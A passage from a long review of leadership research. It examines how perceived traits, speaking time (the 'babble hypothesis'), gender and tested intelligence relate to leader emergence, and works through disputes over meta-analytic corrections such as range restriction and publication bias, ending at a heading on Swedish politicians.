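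They also differ over what happens when a group's loyalties or rivals change. In social identity theory, being a typical member should matter more as people become more attached to the group. A trade union that defines itself against management may favour a militant leader, but turn to a moderate once its main rival is a more radical union. If members were looking for someone who fits their idea of a leader, a new rival would matter only if it changed that idea.

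Seeming clever helps in almost any group if people look for a typical leader. If they look for a typical member instead, it should help in a chess club but could be a handicap in a movement that distrusts experts. This is another reason very intelligent people might fail to emerge as leaders, besides the difficulty others have in following them.

Most studies of emergence cannot distinguish between the theories, because they use groups of strangers who meet for an hour. Such groups have little identity to represent, so social identity theory would also predict that members rely on a general idea of a leader. Laboratory results may therefore exaggerate how much seeming like a leader matters in a political party, a church or an old family firm.

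### Traits that help and traits that only appear to

Groups can also be wrong about which traits make a good leader. Antonakis's ascription-actuality theory allows for this by describing two routes from a trait to leadership. On the actuality route, the trait gives someone a skill that improves results, as when intelligence helps a leader solve a problem. On the ascription route, observers associate the trait with good leadership, and the person emerges as leader whether or not the trait is useful. People who emerge this way will lead well only if they also have useful traits, or if others' deference makes them more confident and therefore more effective.

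Height correlates at .24 with leader emergence, so it predicts who will lead about as well as an intelligence test does. It also correlates at .18 with performance, possibly because tall people receive more respect and gain confidence from it. Age may work similarly. Observers assume that older people have more experience and that experience makes better leaders, but Antonakis cites research in which neither age nor experience was related to leadership ability.

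People can often pick the winner of an election from the candidates' faces. Todorov and colleagues (2005) showed adults photographs of the winner and runner-up in American congressional races, using only candidates the adults did not recognise. The candidate who looked more competent had won about 70 percent of the time, even when the adults saw the photographs for only one second. In a later study by Antonakis and Dalgas, children chose which of two candidates they would want as captain of their boat. They picked winners about as well as adults did, although they were certainly not judging policies. These results do not prove that faces decide elections, since parties might run their most impressive-looking candidates in seats they expect to win.

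Groups can also make the opposite mistake and overlook a trait that would help a leader. Antonakis suspects that voters do this with intelligence because they think very clever candidates are out of touch. Among American presidents, estimated intelligence correlates at .55 with ratings of greatness. Antonakis argues that if voters had selected strongly for intelligence, all presidents would be highly intelligent and the correlation would be close to zero. The argument is sound, but the .55 may be too high because the estimates rest on historical records, whose writers often knew how the presidency had turned out. They may have inferred a president's intelligence from his success, the same backward inference that the viewers of the videotapes made.

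Whichever theory is right, a group that chooses its own leader can respond only to what it notices, so an ability's effect on emergence depends on how well others can judge it and how much they value it in a leader, not on how much it would help the group. An ability that could save a company from bankruptcy would do little to help someone emerge as leader if colleagues could not see it or did not want it in a leader. A low correlation between an ability and emergence is therefore poor evidence that the ability is useless.

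A capable person's successes can make their abilities more visible over time. But colleagues also give credit for lucky successes, and someone the group never trusts with a project has no results to show. A faster way to gain influence is to behave as the group expects a leader to behave. Forsyth and Nye observe that skilled leaders adjust how they present themselves to suit their followers' expectations. Working out those expectations also takes mental ability, but of a kind that standard intelligence tests are not designed to measure.

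## Speaking time and the babble hypothesis

Talking a lot is one of the easiest ways to look like a leader. MacLaren and colleagues describe the correlation between speaking time and leader emergence as large and well established, and psychologists usually call a correlation large if it is at least .50. If it is .50, the more talkative of two people would rank higher on leader emergence 67 percent of the time. The more extraverted person would rank higher about 60 percent of the time, and the person with the higher intelligence test score 56 percent of the time.

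The babble hypothesis is an extreme explanation of this pattern. It holds that whether a person emerges as a leader depends only on how much they say, not on the quality of what they say. If it is right, a group member who talks for ten minutes and makes useless suggestions is as likely to be treated as the leader as one who talks for ten minutes and makes sensible ones.

A weaker claim is that the quality of what people say matters as well as the amount. A member who makes sensible comments would then have an advantage, but another member might overcome it by talking for twenty minutes. Much of the evidence for the babble hypothesis supports only this weaker claim, because it shows that amount has an effect but not that quality has none.

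### Experiments on amount and quality

Some early researchers tested whether changing how much people spoke would change their standing in the group. In 1965 Alex Bavelas and his colleagues had small groups discuss a problem and then rank their members on leadership. They picked a quiet, low-ranked member of each group and gave everyone a private signal light. They told everyone that green meant a contribution had helped the discussion and red meant it had not, but in the next discussion they gave the quiet member green lights for speaking up and gave the others red ones. The quiet member talked much more, rose in the leadership rankings, and kept some of the gain in a third discussion without lights.

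This is good evidence that a person's standing can change while their intelligence and personality stay the same. However, the lights may have affected more than speaking time. Green lights probably made the quiet member more confident, and red ones may have made the usual leaders step back.

In 1958, Henry Riecken gave either the most or the least talkative member of a group a hint about a clever solution. Groups adopted the solution more often when the talkative member had the hint, although the idea was equally good either way. Riecken measured influence over a decision, not leadership, but his result suggests that quiet people have trouble getting credit even for ideas they voice.

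Neither experiment tested whether the quality of what people say matters, but Sorrentino and Boutillier did in 1975. They placed a trained accomplice in problem-solving groups, where he talked either a lot or a little and made either good or poor contributions. The other members thought him more competent when his contributions were good, but their ratings of his leadership ability depended mainly on how much he talked, possibly because they took talking as a sign that he wanted to help the group succeed.

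This experiment comes closest of these to confirming the babble hypothesis, but a single experiment of this size could easily miss a moderate effect of quality. MacLaren and colleagues also object that experiments in this field have restricted how participants could communicate, denied them reliable information, or both. A lack of reliable information biases an experiment towards the babble hypothesis, because members who cannot check whether a suggestion is right have little reason to prefer the person who makes better ones.

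Later work also suggests that the amount people talk matters more than the quality of what they say. Drisdelle (2026), in *Who Gets the Floor?*, a master's thesis at York University in Toronto, cites a 2021 study by Nikoleizig and colleagues in which the amount people talked outweighed their objective performance when others judged who was fit to lead. Performance could still have had some effect on those judgments.

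### MacLaren and colleagues' simulation groups

MacLaren and colleagues wanted a test that let people talk freely and also accounted for their traits. Their study, sponsored by the US Army, involved 256 undergraduate and graduate students in 33 groups of four to ten. Each group played either *BCT Commander*, a military-themed computer simulation, or *CleanStart*, a computer simulation about running a business.

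*New study finds people who speak more are more likely to be...* (Dolan, 2021) describes a study in which each group had ten minutes to plan and then an hour to play a game. The researchers randomly chose one member to operate the game's controls, so the others had to influence the game mainly by speaking. They recorded the sessions and measured the total time each person spoke. After planning and again after playing, every member named one to five people who had emerged as leaders. Each person's leadership score was the number of votes they received.

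Students who spoke longer received more votes, even after the researchers accounted for cognitive ability, personality, gender, prior knowledge of the game and who had been the operator. MacLaren (2021), in *Speaking Time and Leadership*, says that speaking time was far more strongly associated with leader emergence than any of the ability or personality tests. Gender had the second-strongest association, though it was much weaker, and the effects of the traits were "drowned out".

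Men received about one more vote than women, even after accounting for men's longer speaking time. That is a considerable advantage, since an average group had about eight members and a person could get votes from only seven others. The gap was larger among the people who received the most votes in their group. It did not seem to be related to any visible difference in the quality of men's and women's participation.

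These results are strong evidence that the amount people speak matters, but they do not show that the quality of what they say is irrelevant. An intelligence test measures how well someone solves standard problems, not whether their remarks in a particular game were useful. A student of average intelligence who has played similar games can make better suggestions about tanks than a clever student who has not. MacLaren told Dolan that researchers may not yet have found a good way to score the content of speech without observer bias.

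People who talk a lot may also be doing something useful. MacLaren gives the example of someone who opens a meeting, summarises what has happened so far, asks and answers questions, and ends by assigning tasks. That person may well speak more than anyone else, and the group has good reason to see them as its leader. Calling this babble would be misleading. But MacLaren adds that unhelpful or even counterproductive talk can also make someone seem like a good leader if there is enough of it.

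### Talk that comes from being treated as a leader

Speaking time could correlate with votes for leader even if speaking more did not win anyone votes. Suppose Leila is tall and looks confident, and within two minutes the others are treating her as the leader. They direct their questions to her, so she ends up speaking more than anyone else. She also receives the most votes, but she would have received them even if she had spoken less. Controlling for her intelligence and personality does not solve this problem, because her extra speaking time came from how the others treated her.

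Statisticians call this problem endogeneity. They usually address it by predicting how long each person will speak from facts that were settled before the discussion started, then checking whether people with a higher predicted speaking time get more votes. The minutes Leila spent answering questions are not part of her predicted time, so they cannot inflate the result. MacLaren and colleagues accounted for endogeneity and still found that speaking time had a direct effect on leader emergence.

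The remedy relies on the hard-to-check assumption that whatever predicts speaking time affects votes only by making people talk. Extraversion, for instance, would be a poor choice of predictor, because extraverts may also smile and gesture more, which could win them votes even when they are silent. A role assigned by lottery is better because it is unrelated to personality. But it can still violate the assumption, since a student who sits at the controls may look as if they are in charge.

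MacLaren wonders whether the duration of speech matters in itself or stands in for other behaviour, such as interrupting people, posture or changes in vocal pitch. If it stands in for other behaviour, someone who talked for longer without changing anything else might not be more likely to emerge as a leader.

### The Everest teams

In *Signaling with babble?*, Loignon, Bergeron and colleagues used signalling theory to study speaking time. When people cannot directly observe what they want to know, such as who would make a good leader, they often rely on a visible sign instead. Speaking time can work as a sign only if groupmates notice it, so the researchers tested whether they do.

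Researchers had 198 students in 38 teams attempt a simulated climb of Mount Everest over Zoom. LSU's *Talk It Out, Babble On* (2025), an article from one researcher's university, explains that members had to share what they knew to reach the summit. For example, one might have a weather forecast and another might have information about a climber's health. The researchers assigned the roles at random. Afterwards, members ranked one another by how much they had led and judged how much each had spoken. The researchers used the Zoom recordings to measure each person's actual share of speaking time.

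Group members were good at noticing how much others talked, and they were more likely to see someone as a leader if they thought that person had talked a lot. Seeing someone as a leader may have led members to overestimate how much that person had talked, but the speaking time in the recordings also predicted who emerged as a leader.

Loignon and colleagues also looked at how speech varied over time. If two people each speak for fifteen minutes, one might speak a little at every stage while the other dominates a single stage. This variation did not have the same effect as total speaking time. LSU reports that the study could measure these patterns but could not show whether they caused anyone to rank higher, so it remains unknown whether a group prefers a steady speaker to one who talks in bursts.

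The university's article says the experiment showed that speaking more causes people to see the speaker as a leader. This is a little too strong, because the researchers randomised roles, including that of team leader, and not speaking time. Center for Creative Leadership's *Chatterboxes in Charge* (2025), which two of the researchers wrote, reports that the team leaders spoke two and a half times as much as ordinary members and four times as much as observers.

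A lottery chose the leaders, so talkative people taking the role cannot explain the gap in speaking time. The two researchers conclude that the title alone made people talk, since the leaders had no rewards to offer and no special information. But they overlook that the leaders also decided when the team would move to the next stage, and somebody who has to announce a decision will usually ask for opinions and explain the choice. Still, that kind of talk is unlikely to account for the whole of a gap this large.

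The title also makes it harder to isolate the effect of talk. If the people with the title spoke more and ranked higher, their speaking may have raised their rank, but groupmates may also have ranked them higher simply because they were officially the leader. An analysis that uses the randomly assigned roles to predict speaking time must assume that the title had no such direct effect on rank, or remove that effect.

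### Men, women and the same number of minutes

After accounting for speaking time, Loignon and colleagues found no significant difference in how readily men and women emerged as leaders. This seems to contradict the extra vote that men received in MacLaren and colleagues' groups. The newer study had only 38 teams, so it could have missed a modest gap. The settings also differed, and students playing a war game may have expected a man to lead.

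Drisdelle found that women spoke less than men, and that this helped explain why they were less likely to become informal leaders. She designed her research to hide participants' identities and give everyone an equal opportunity to speak. If groupmates did not know who was a woman, they could not have rated women lower for being women, so any gap had to come from how people behaved. In MacLaren and colleagues' groups, members knew each other's gender, and men had an advantage beyond their extra speaking time. Women may lose some votes because they speak less and others because groups give them less credit for speaking.

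Telling women to talk more may therefore not close the gap. Drisdelle cites a 2011 study by Brescoll in which people viewed talkative women less favourably than equally talkative men. Schmid Mast's 2002 meta-analysis, *Dominance as expressed and inferred through speaking time*, likewise found a stronger link between speaking time and dominance for men than for women. However, MacLaren says there is already evidence that increasing a person's speaking time improves later evaluations of their leadership, including for speakers from minority groups.

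### Cause, willingness or status

Speaking time could correlate with leadership because talking makes people leaders, because people who want to lead talk more, or because groups let their leaders talk. All three explanations have some evidence, though not equally strong evidence.

The signal-light experiment is the clearest evidence that speaking more helps a person become a leader, because the researchers chose who would speak more. The corrected analysis by MacLaren and colleagues also supports this conclusion.

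How much people talk also partly reflects their willingness to take charge. Rogers and Jones (1975), in *Effects of Dominance Tendencies on Floor Holding and Interruption Behavior*, formed 18 pairs, each with one person who had scored high on a test of dominance and one who had scored low. In a fifteen-minute discussion, the more dominant person held the floor more and tried to interrupt more often. But people who stay quiet may still want to lead. Drisdelle found that women were more likely than men to prefer that everyone in a group have an equal say, and a person with that view may hold back to let others speak.

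Status seems to affect how much people talk more than personality does. Schmid Mast found that speaking time was more strongly related to dominance when researchers assigned people a dominant role than when dominance was a personality trait. This fits the large gap between leaders and members in the Everest teams. It also means that a small early advantage can grow. Someone who speaks first gains a little status, the others then leave that person more room to speak, and the additional talk brings more status. The correlation at the end of the session will therefore exaggerate how much a person could gain by deciding to say more.

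Listeners also treat talking as a stronger sign of dominance than it is. In Schmid Mast's meta-analysis, speaking time was more closely related to how dominant people seemed than to how dominant they were. The relationship between speaking time and dominance was stronger in larger groups, perhaps because each person has less time to speak, so anyone who takes a large share stands out.

The evidence is weaker for groups with an established hierarchy, where formal positions are already known and a head of department, for example, does not need to talk to be recognised as the head. MacLaren says that few studies have looked at such groups, and that their results are less consistent than those from the laboratory.

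### Does intelligence work through talk?

MacLaren and colleagues controlled for how long people spoke, so intelligence may affect who leads even though their results seem to show no effect. If intelligent people have more to say and win votes by saying it, controlling for speaking time removes that benefit from the estimate, much as controlling for education removed part of the effect of intelligence among the British employees.

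If speaking time correlates with emergence at .50, test scores would have to correlate with speaking time at .38 for talk to account for the whole correlation of .19 between test scores and emergence. One of the Loignon study's researchers says that speaking time is associated with measures of intelligence, but probably not that strongly. In Prüfer's experiments, intelligence correlated at only about .14 with taking the initiative. If the figure for speaking time is similar, talk would account for about .07 of the .19, or a little over a third. This is only a guess, because initiative and speaking time are different things. But it suggests that the strict babble hypothesis is false and that intelligent people also gain votes in other ways, perhaps including the quality of what they say.

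Most of the variation in speaking time must come from something other than intelligence, such as personality, assigned roles or chance. Groups that treat talking as a sign of ability will therefore often be wrong, as Anderson and Kilduff's mathematics groups were. MacLaren also cites research by Anita Woolley and her colleagues in which groups with very unequal speaking time performed worse.

An able person who knows this can decide to speak more, and the experiment with the lights suggests that it would help. But the group's limited time limits the benefit. If eight people share an hour and speak one at a time, they average seven and a half minutes each, and one person can speak for longer only if others speak less. The LSU article recommends that people in a group with a dominant talker speak more themselves, to dilute that person's influence. If everyone did this, nobody could stand out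 by talking more than the rest.

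## Disputes over how the correlations are calculated

Researchers make different choices when they combine the results of many studies into a single correlation. The observed correlation between intelligence test scores and leader emergence is .19. Some of the disputed choices would raise that figure, others would lower it, and a few would leave it unchanged but affect what we can conclude from it.

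### Measurement error

To correct for measurement error, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of two reliabilities:

corrected r = r / √(reliability of the test × reliability of the leadership measure)

Reliability is how closely two measurements of the same thing agree, such as two versions of a test, with 1 for perfect agreement. In the 2004 meta-analysis, intelligence and all kinds of leadership correlated at .17. Correcting for imperfect reliability means dividing that correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the reliabilities are .88 for intelligence and .77 for leadership, the square root is about .82 and the corrected correlation is .21. The same correction raises the correlation between test scores and emergence from .19 to .23.

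The reliability of the leadership measure depends on who does the rating. If two groupmates' ratings correlate at .50, the average of three groupmates' ratings has a reliability of .75. A single boss's rating is less reliable. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) estimates its reliability at .57 when the person rated is a manager and .68 for other employees. If the reliability were .57 instead of .77, the correlation of .17 would become .24.

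But some disagreement between raters may not be error. Antonakis, Day and Schyns (2012), in *Leadership and individual differences*, mention research in which followers see the same leader differently partly because the followers themselves differ. If Petra would follow Julia but Ahmed would not, both may be reporting accurately. Emergence means being seen as a leader, so a correction that treats all disagreement as error will be somewhat too large. For test scores and emergence, the dispute is only over where the correlation falls between .19 and .23.

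### Range restriction

The correction for range restriction uses u, the standard deviation of test scores in the sample divided by that in the population:

corrected r = (r/u) / √(1 + r²(1/u² − 1))

Take the correlation of .21 and a u of .835, which means that scores in the sample vary about a sixth less than in the population. Dividing .21 by .835 gives .251, the square root is 1.01, and the result is .25. Judge and colleagues reached .27 because they corrected study by study instead of applying one average ratio. The size of the correction depends heavily on u:

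| u | .21 becomes |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | .21 |
| .90 | .23 |
| .835 | .25 |
| .70 | .29 |

In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that such corrections had often been far too large, including some they had relied on themselves. They examined how well tests predict job performance among applicants. Most studies of this question test current employees, so nobody knows how much the original applicants' scores varied. Meta-analysts had usually taken u from the few studies that tested applicants and applied it to the rest. In one European meta-analysis of intelligence tests, corrections for rating error and range restriction raised the correlation from .29 to .62. The researchers had estimated u from 20 of the 120 studies, although 78 percent of the 120 tested current employees.

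An employer who hires the top half of applicants on a test reduces the standard deviation of scores among those hired to .60 of its original size. But most employees in these studies were hired some other way, for example through an interview. If interview results correlate at .50 with the test, hiring only the top 30 percent of interviewees still leaves the standard deviation of test scores at .90 of its original size. Sackett and colleagues therefore recommended making no correction in studies of current employees when the necessary information is missing, because they preferred a slight underestimate to a large overestimate.

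This recommendation drew several objections. In *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, Ones and Viswesvaran (2023) argue that researchers should correct a correlation whenever scores in the sample vary less than in the wider population, whatever the reason, such as employers having dismissed the weakest employees and promoted the best. They also reject caution as a principle, because "conservative estimates are by definition biased estimates".

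In *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, Mendoza and Le (2023) report that u averages in the .70s for ability tests and in the .90s for personality traits, and that many employers select on a combination of measures. The sum of two unrelated, equally weighted tests correlates at .71 with each of them. By Sackett and colleagues' own formula, hiring the top 30 percent on that sum would reduce the standard deviation on each test to about .79 of its value among applicants.

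The two sides also disagree about a basic piece of evidence, a large set of studies of the American government's General Aptitude Test Battery. In 1983 John Hunter estimated u at .67, which Sackett and colleagues consider implausible. A later set of 264 similar studies gave .94. Ones and Viswesvaran answer that the standard deviations reported for each sample in the test manual appear to confirm Hunter's value. A correlation of .21 would be corrected to .31 using Hunter's ratio and to .22 using the later one.

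Even so, the two sides disagree less about the principle than they appear to. In *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, a reply to critics, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) endorse the correction when researchers have the information it requires.

### Whether the criticism applies to leadership

The criticism applies only partly to the research on leadership. Judge and colleagues corrected each study separately, which is close to the ideal that Sackett and colleagues describe, rather than applying a ratio from studies of applicants to every study. Their correction was also modest, raising the correlation from .21 to .27, whereas the corrections in the European meta-analysis more than doubled its correlation.

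A ratio of .835 is also realistic for students, who make up many of the samples in studies of emergence. In data from 174 American colleges and universities that Sackett and colleagues cite, the standard deviation of admissions test scores was on average 1.2 times as large among a college's applicants as among its enrolled students, which makes u about .83. Applicants to a single college vary less than the whole population, so a correction based on .835 may be too small for student samples.

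The population the researcher has in mind matters more. Test scores vary about 10 percent less among applicants for a particular job than in the national workforce. For Judge and colleagues' result to apply to such applicants, u should be about .93, which would lower the corrected correlation from .25 to .23. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, find that applicants for the same occupation have become more alike as education has spread, and that the appropriate correction is now minimal in about 75 percent of cases. An employer choosing a team leader from a group of graduates should therefore ignore the correction, but someone who wants to know how intelligence relates to leadership among people in general should keep it.

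Range restriction also affects the comparison between intelligence and extraversion. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, warn that rankings of predictors mislead when researchers correct only some of them for range restriction. If u is .90 for extraversion, its correlation with leadership rises from .31 to about .34. The correlation for intelligence is .27, so extraversion's lead would grow from .04 to about .07.

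### Studies that nobody published

The correlation between intelligence and leadership was .31 in published studies and .23 in unpublished ones, as would be expected if journals favour strong results. Judge and colleagues' average of .27 includes both, so it allows for some of this bias, but they may have missed other unpublished studies.

The average correlation across the 94 published and 57 unpublished samples, counting each sample equally, is .28. If Judge and colleagues missed another 100 unpublished samples, and these averaged .23 like the unpublished ones they found, including them would lower the average to .26. The average would fall much further only if the missing results were much weaker. If they averaged zero, it would be .17. That seems unlikely, because researchers would have had to withhold a large number of studies that found no relationship, while the unpublished studies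 that Judge and colleagues found still showed a clear one.

### Ratings from the same people

A correlation is usually too high when the same people supply both measures. Amari's (2023) master's thesis, *When Do Effect Sizes Actually Capture Effects?*, lists this among the main reasons not to take correlations in leadership research at face value. The problem is serious for the correlation of .60 between perceived intelligence and emergence, but it barely affects the .19 for tested intelligence, because groupmates rate only the leadership.

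Personality is an intermediate case. The sources are separate when people describe their own personality and others rate their leadership. But a study by Colbert and her colleagues, summarised by Antonakis and colleagues, added observers' ratings of personality to the participants' own. In leaderless group discussions, observers' ratings of extraversion explained more of the variance in leadership than any other measure. This may be because observers judge how outgoing participants are better than the participants do, or because observers describe anyone who takes charge as extraverted. Personality's advantage over intelligence will look larger in studies that use such ratings.

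### One member's lead is another's loss

Most statistical methods assume that each person's score is independent of everyone else's, which is untrue when a group ranks its members. In a group of four, the ranks always add up to ten, so one person can move up only if another moves down.

Someone who scores 115 on an intelligence test may be the most able member of one group and the least able of another. Researchers who correlate raw test scores with rank within the group ignore this. If they assign people to groups at random and only a person's standing relative to the group matters, the raw correlation equals the within-group correlation multiplied by √(1 − 1/n), where n is the size of the group. For groups of four, the multiplier is .87, so a raw correlation of .19 would correspond to .22 between relative intelligence and rank. The gap is smaller in larger groups. It is also smaller when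 members rate each other on a scale, since several people can then receive high marks.

Dependence between members of the same group can also make results look more precise than they are. If the members of some groups are all bright and also generous in their ratings, a hundred groups of four contain less information than 400 unrelated people, and the usual margin of error will be too small. Antonakis and colleagues recommend calculating margins of error that allow for clustering and including each group's average in the analysis, so that members are compared with their own groupmates. These changes would make the results of some individual studies less certain, but they matter less for the pooled average, because most of its uncertainty comes from real differences between studies.

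### Mixing emergence with effectiveness

Pooling different kinds of leadership makes the estimate less specific but changes it little. The overall correlation of .17 combines emergence with effectiveness, while the correlation for emergence alone is .19. Applying both corrections to .19, with the same reliabilities and a u of .835, gives .23 after the first and .27 after both. Judge and colleagues' own corrected estimate for test scores and emergence is .25, which lies between these two values.

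The use of student samples creates a further problem that statistical correction cannot remove. The correction for range restriction assumes that each additional point of intelligence has the same effect at every level. If extra intelligence helps less at the top of the range, as in Simonton's models, studies of able students measure the flattest part of the curve, and the corrected correlation will still be too low for the general population. On the other hand, students in these experiments are usually strangers working on an unfamiliar problem with nothing at stake, and no calculation can show how closely their behaviour resembles that of colleagues who have worked together for years.

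### A correlation is not an effect

Even a perfectly measured correlation would not show that intelligence makes people leaders. Amari argues that researchers should not call correlations "effect sizes", because an effect is something a cause produces. For example, children of wealthy parents may attend better schools, do better on tests and grow up expecting to be in charge. Test scores and leadership would then be correlated even if intelligence did nothing to help people lead.

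Antonakis and colleagues want researchers to test traits together, so that one trait's influence is not attributed to another. Controlling for extraversion would change the estimate for intelligence only slightly. Average correlations between ability and personality are only around .10, according to a meta-analysis that Sackett and colleagues cite. If intelligence correlates at .10 with extraversion, and extraversion correlates at .21 with leadership, then holding extraversion constant lowers the correlation between intelligence and leadership from .19 to about .17. Family background could matter more, because it may influence both education and ambition.

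Antonakis and colleagues are more optimistic about traits than about behaviour. They point out that employees' satisfaction does not change a leader's intelligence, but may well change the leader's behaviour. Genetic inheritance also randomises traits to a large extent. This is a good argument against reverse causation, but a weaker one against confounding by family background, because inheritance is random only between children of the same parents, who also grow up in similar homes.

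Longitudinal studies measure ability before people become leaders. Daly and colleagues measured it in childhood and found that it predicted who later held leadership positions, though parents' income could explain some of that association.

Comparing siblings controls for family background more directly. If the more able of two siblings more often becomes a manager, their shared upbringing cannot be the reason. PsyPost's *Specific cognitive skills rival general intelligence in predicting socioeconomic success* describes research in which specific mental abilities still predicted education, income and job prestige when the researchers compared siblings. Leadership was not among the outcomes, but management jobs tend to bring higher incomes and prestige, so the result makes it less likely that family background fully explains the link between ability and leadership. Comparing identical twins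 would be an even stricter test, since they also share their genes.

*Genetics, leadership position, and well-being* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2022) provides another check, using genetic data on 248,640 Britons, 17 percent of whom had managerial or supervisory jobs. It estimates genetic correlations, which measure how far the genetic variants that influence one trait also influence another. The genetic correlation between holding a leadership position and intelligence was .20, with a margin of error from .11 to .30. The correlation with extraversion was .51, but its margin of error ran from .01 to 1.01, so the two traits can't be ranked on this evidence.

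A promotion cannot change anyone's genes, so the link with intelligence does not arise only because leading improves test scores. But parents who pass on their genes also shape their children's home environment, and the same genetic variants may help people get the degrees that employers ask for. The genetic correlation of .20 is therefore not an estimate of how much intelligence itself affects who becomes a leader. It is close to the observed correlation of .19 partly by coincidence, because the two figures measure different things.

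Experiments would be the most convincing evidence, but nobody can assign intelligence at random. Amari pooled laboratory and field experiments on leadership with 18,402 participants in total, but these show how leaders influence followers and provide little evidence about who becomes a leader. Researchers could come closer by moving people at random between groups of higher and lower average ability. This would change each person's relative standing but not their intelligence, and researchers could check whether their leadership ratings changed too. They could also give a randomly chosen member the solution to a problem, as Riecken did with his hint. That would test whether knowing more helps someone to lead, but not whether the ability to keep finding good answers does.

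Together, these designs make it likely that at least some of the correlation is causal, but they do not establish how much. The causal effect could be well below .19 if family background matters a great deal.

### Traits that work only in combination

Judge and colleagues suggested that intelligence may help someone lead only if they also have certain other traits. If so, each trait could be essential and still correlate only weakly with leadership.

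If leading required five unrelated traits, such as intelligence, assertiveness, calmness, diligence and a wish to lead, and half the population had enough of each, one person in 32 would have all five. If all of those people led and nobody else did, one in 16 people with enough intelligence would lead, and none of the rest would. The correlation between having enough intelligence and leading would be .18, almost the same as the real one, even though nobody could lead without enough intelligence.

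Researchers usually combine traits by adding up weighted scores, which would also miss this. The best weighted sum of the five traits would correlate at .40 with leading. Multiplying the traits, each scored 1 for enough and 0 for not enough, would predict every case correctly.

Real leadership is not like this, since plenty of anxious or disorganised people lead, but a milder version is plausible. It would explain why intelligence predicted leadership only among directive leaders, although most of that evidence is about how effective leaders are. Antonakis and colleagues recommend methods that sort people into groups with similar trait profiles, which can reveal combinations that analysing one trait at a time would hide.

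If the effects of the traits do multiply, the correlation of .19 is still the right figure for predicting whether someone with a high intelligence test score will emerge as a leader when their other traits are unknown. But it would understate how much intelligence matters for people who have the other traits and overstate how much it matters for people who lack them.

### A defensible range for test scores and emergence

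The correlation between an actual test score and leader emergence is probably between .16 and .19 in samples like those researchers have studied. The upper figure is the observed average. The lower figure is about 15 percent smaller because the average in unpublished studies was that far below the average of all studies.

A correlation of .20 to .30 between intelligence itself and leader emergence across the whole population is defensible. Correcting .19 for measurement error and then reducing it for publication bias gives .20. Correcting it for measurement error and range restriction gives .27, and using a u in the .70s, which Oh and colleagues consider normal for ability tests, would raise that to about .30. The published estimate of .25 is in the middle of this range. No resolution of these disputes could plausibly raise the average to the 1986 estimate of .50 or reduce it to zero, although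 the correlation in a particular setting may be far from the average.

If the correlation is .16, the more intelligent of two people would rank higher on leader emergence 55 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent if it is .30.

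## From small groups to companies and governments

A leaderless group discussion lasts about an hour, and the person who emerges as leader gains no budget and cannot dismiss anyone. The results might therefore reveal little about who runs a company or a state. In Britain, Sweden and Finland, researchers can use records to link tests that people took as children or at 18 to the positions they held decades later. These studies measure who holds leadership positions rather than who emerges as leader in a group, so comparing them with the discussion studies also shows whether the two outcomes have similar causes.

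### What changes outside the laboratory

In a student group, members recognise the leader they will follow. Employees rarely choose their boss, and a board of directors may appoint a chief executive whom most of the staff have never met. In Sweden, parties rank the candidates for parliament before voters see the list, and the largest party in a town's governing coalition picks the mayor. The people making these choices can ask candidates for degrees, references and past results.

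In a company or government, a manager may also watch a subordinate for years, while a student in a small group judges strangers after an hour. The extra time should help able people who make a poor first impression, as it seemed to in the Cornish choirs and chess clubs. But a long record can also mislead, since people credit leaders for success the leaders did not cause.

The effect of higher stakes is harder to predict. Students lose almost nothing by accepting a confident groupmate's wrong answer, but a board may lose a fortune by appointing the wrong person, so it has more reason to check its choice. High stakes also put leaders under stress, however, and intelligence was almost unrelated to leadership in the high-stress studies that Judge and colleagues pooled.

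Careers also have barriers that laboratory groups lack. Some employers won't consider a candidate without a degree, and a politician usually needs a party and, in some countries, a lot of money. An owner's child may be able to take over the family firm without any of these.

### Why ability could matter more over a career, or less

One reason to expect a larger correlation is that luck evens out over many groups. In a single discussion, someone may stay quiet because of a headache or because a groupmate happens to know the subject, but their ability stays the same from group to group. Kenny and Zaccaro estimated that 49 to 82 percent of the variance in emergence is stable across groups. If test scores correlate at .19 with emergence in one group, their correlation with a person's average emergence over many groups should be .19 divided by the square root of that share, which is between .21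 and .27.

Schools and employers may also reward ability repeatedly, so that a bright child gets better marks, then a better degree, then a first job with better prospects. This fits research described by PsyPost, in which general intelligence had very little effect on income before age 25, but the effect grew substantially as people got older. Although income is different from leadership, promotion often brings both.

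The correlation could just as plausibly be smaller. Universities and earlier promotions have already filtered the candidates for a company's senior posts, so these candidates differ less in intelligence than people in general do. If the standard deviation of their scores is 70 percent of the population's, a correlation of .19 falls to about .13 among them.

Luck also evens out only if each choice is independent of the last, and in careers the choices often aren't. Someone who gets a first management job through an uncle will have management experience when the next job comes up. The next employer sees that experience but not how the person got it, so the advantage from early luck grows instead of evening out.

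Concordia University's *Childhood affluence and adversity affect kids' chances to become leaders* (2025) describes a study of almost 6,800 Britons born in 1970, who said at 16 whether they had ever got a job through family connections and at 26 whether they supervised or managed anyone. Children from affluent families were more likely to benefit from connections, which helped them into leadership positions. The researchers found no clear evidence that missing opportunities for lack of money kept poorer children out of such positions.

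### From a test at age ten to a management job

Daly, Egan and O'Reilly's study shows the net effect of these influences in ordinary management. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Can Leadership Potential be Predicted at Age 10?*, children born in Britain in 1958 and 1970 took tests of verbal skill and reasoning at age 10 or 11. Once they reached their twenties, researchers asked them roughly every ten years whether they managed other people, and whether they supervised more or fewer than 25.

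Daly and colleagues used statistically adjusted models, which may still fail to account for advantages such as family connections. Their results correspond to a correlation of about .17 to .22, close to the .19 found in small groups.

Decades of schooling and promotion therefore don't seem to make intelligence much more important for reaching management in general. The opposing influences may roughly cancel out, although a test at age ten is also an imperfect measure of adult ability.

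Men had an advantage here, as they did in the laboratory. By age 50, about half of the men and about 30 percent of the women were managers, regardless of cognitive ability. That gap of about 20 percentage points looks larger than the gap of 12 or 13 points between people whose ability in childhood differed by two standard deviations.

Most of these managers led small teams, so the study cannot show who reaches the top of a large organisation.

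### Swedish politicians and chief executives

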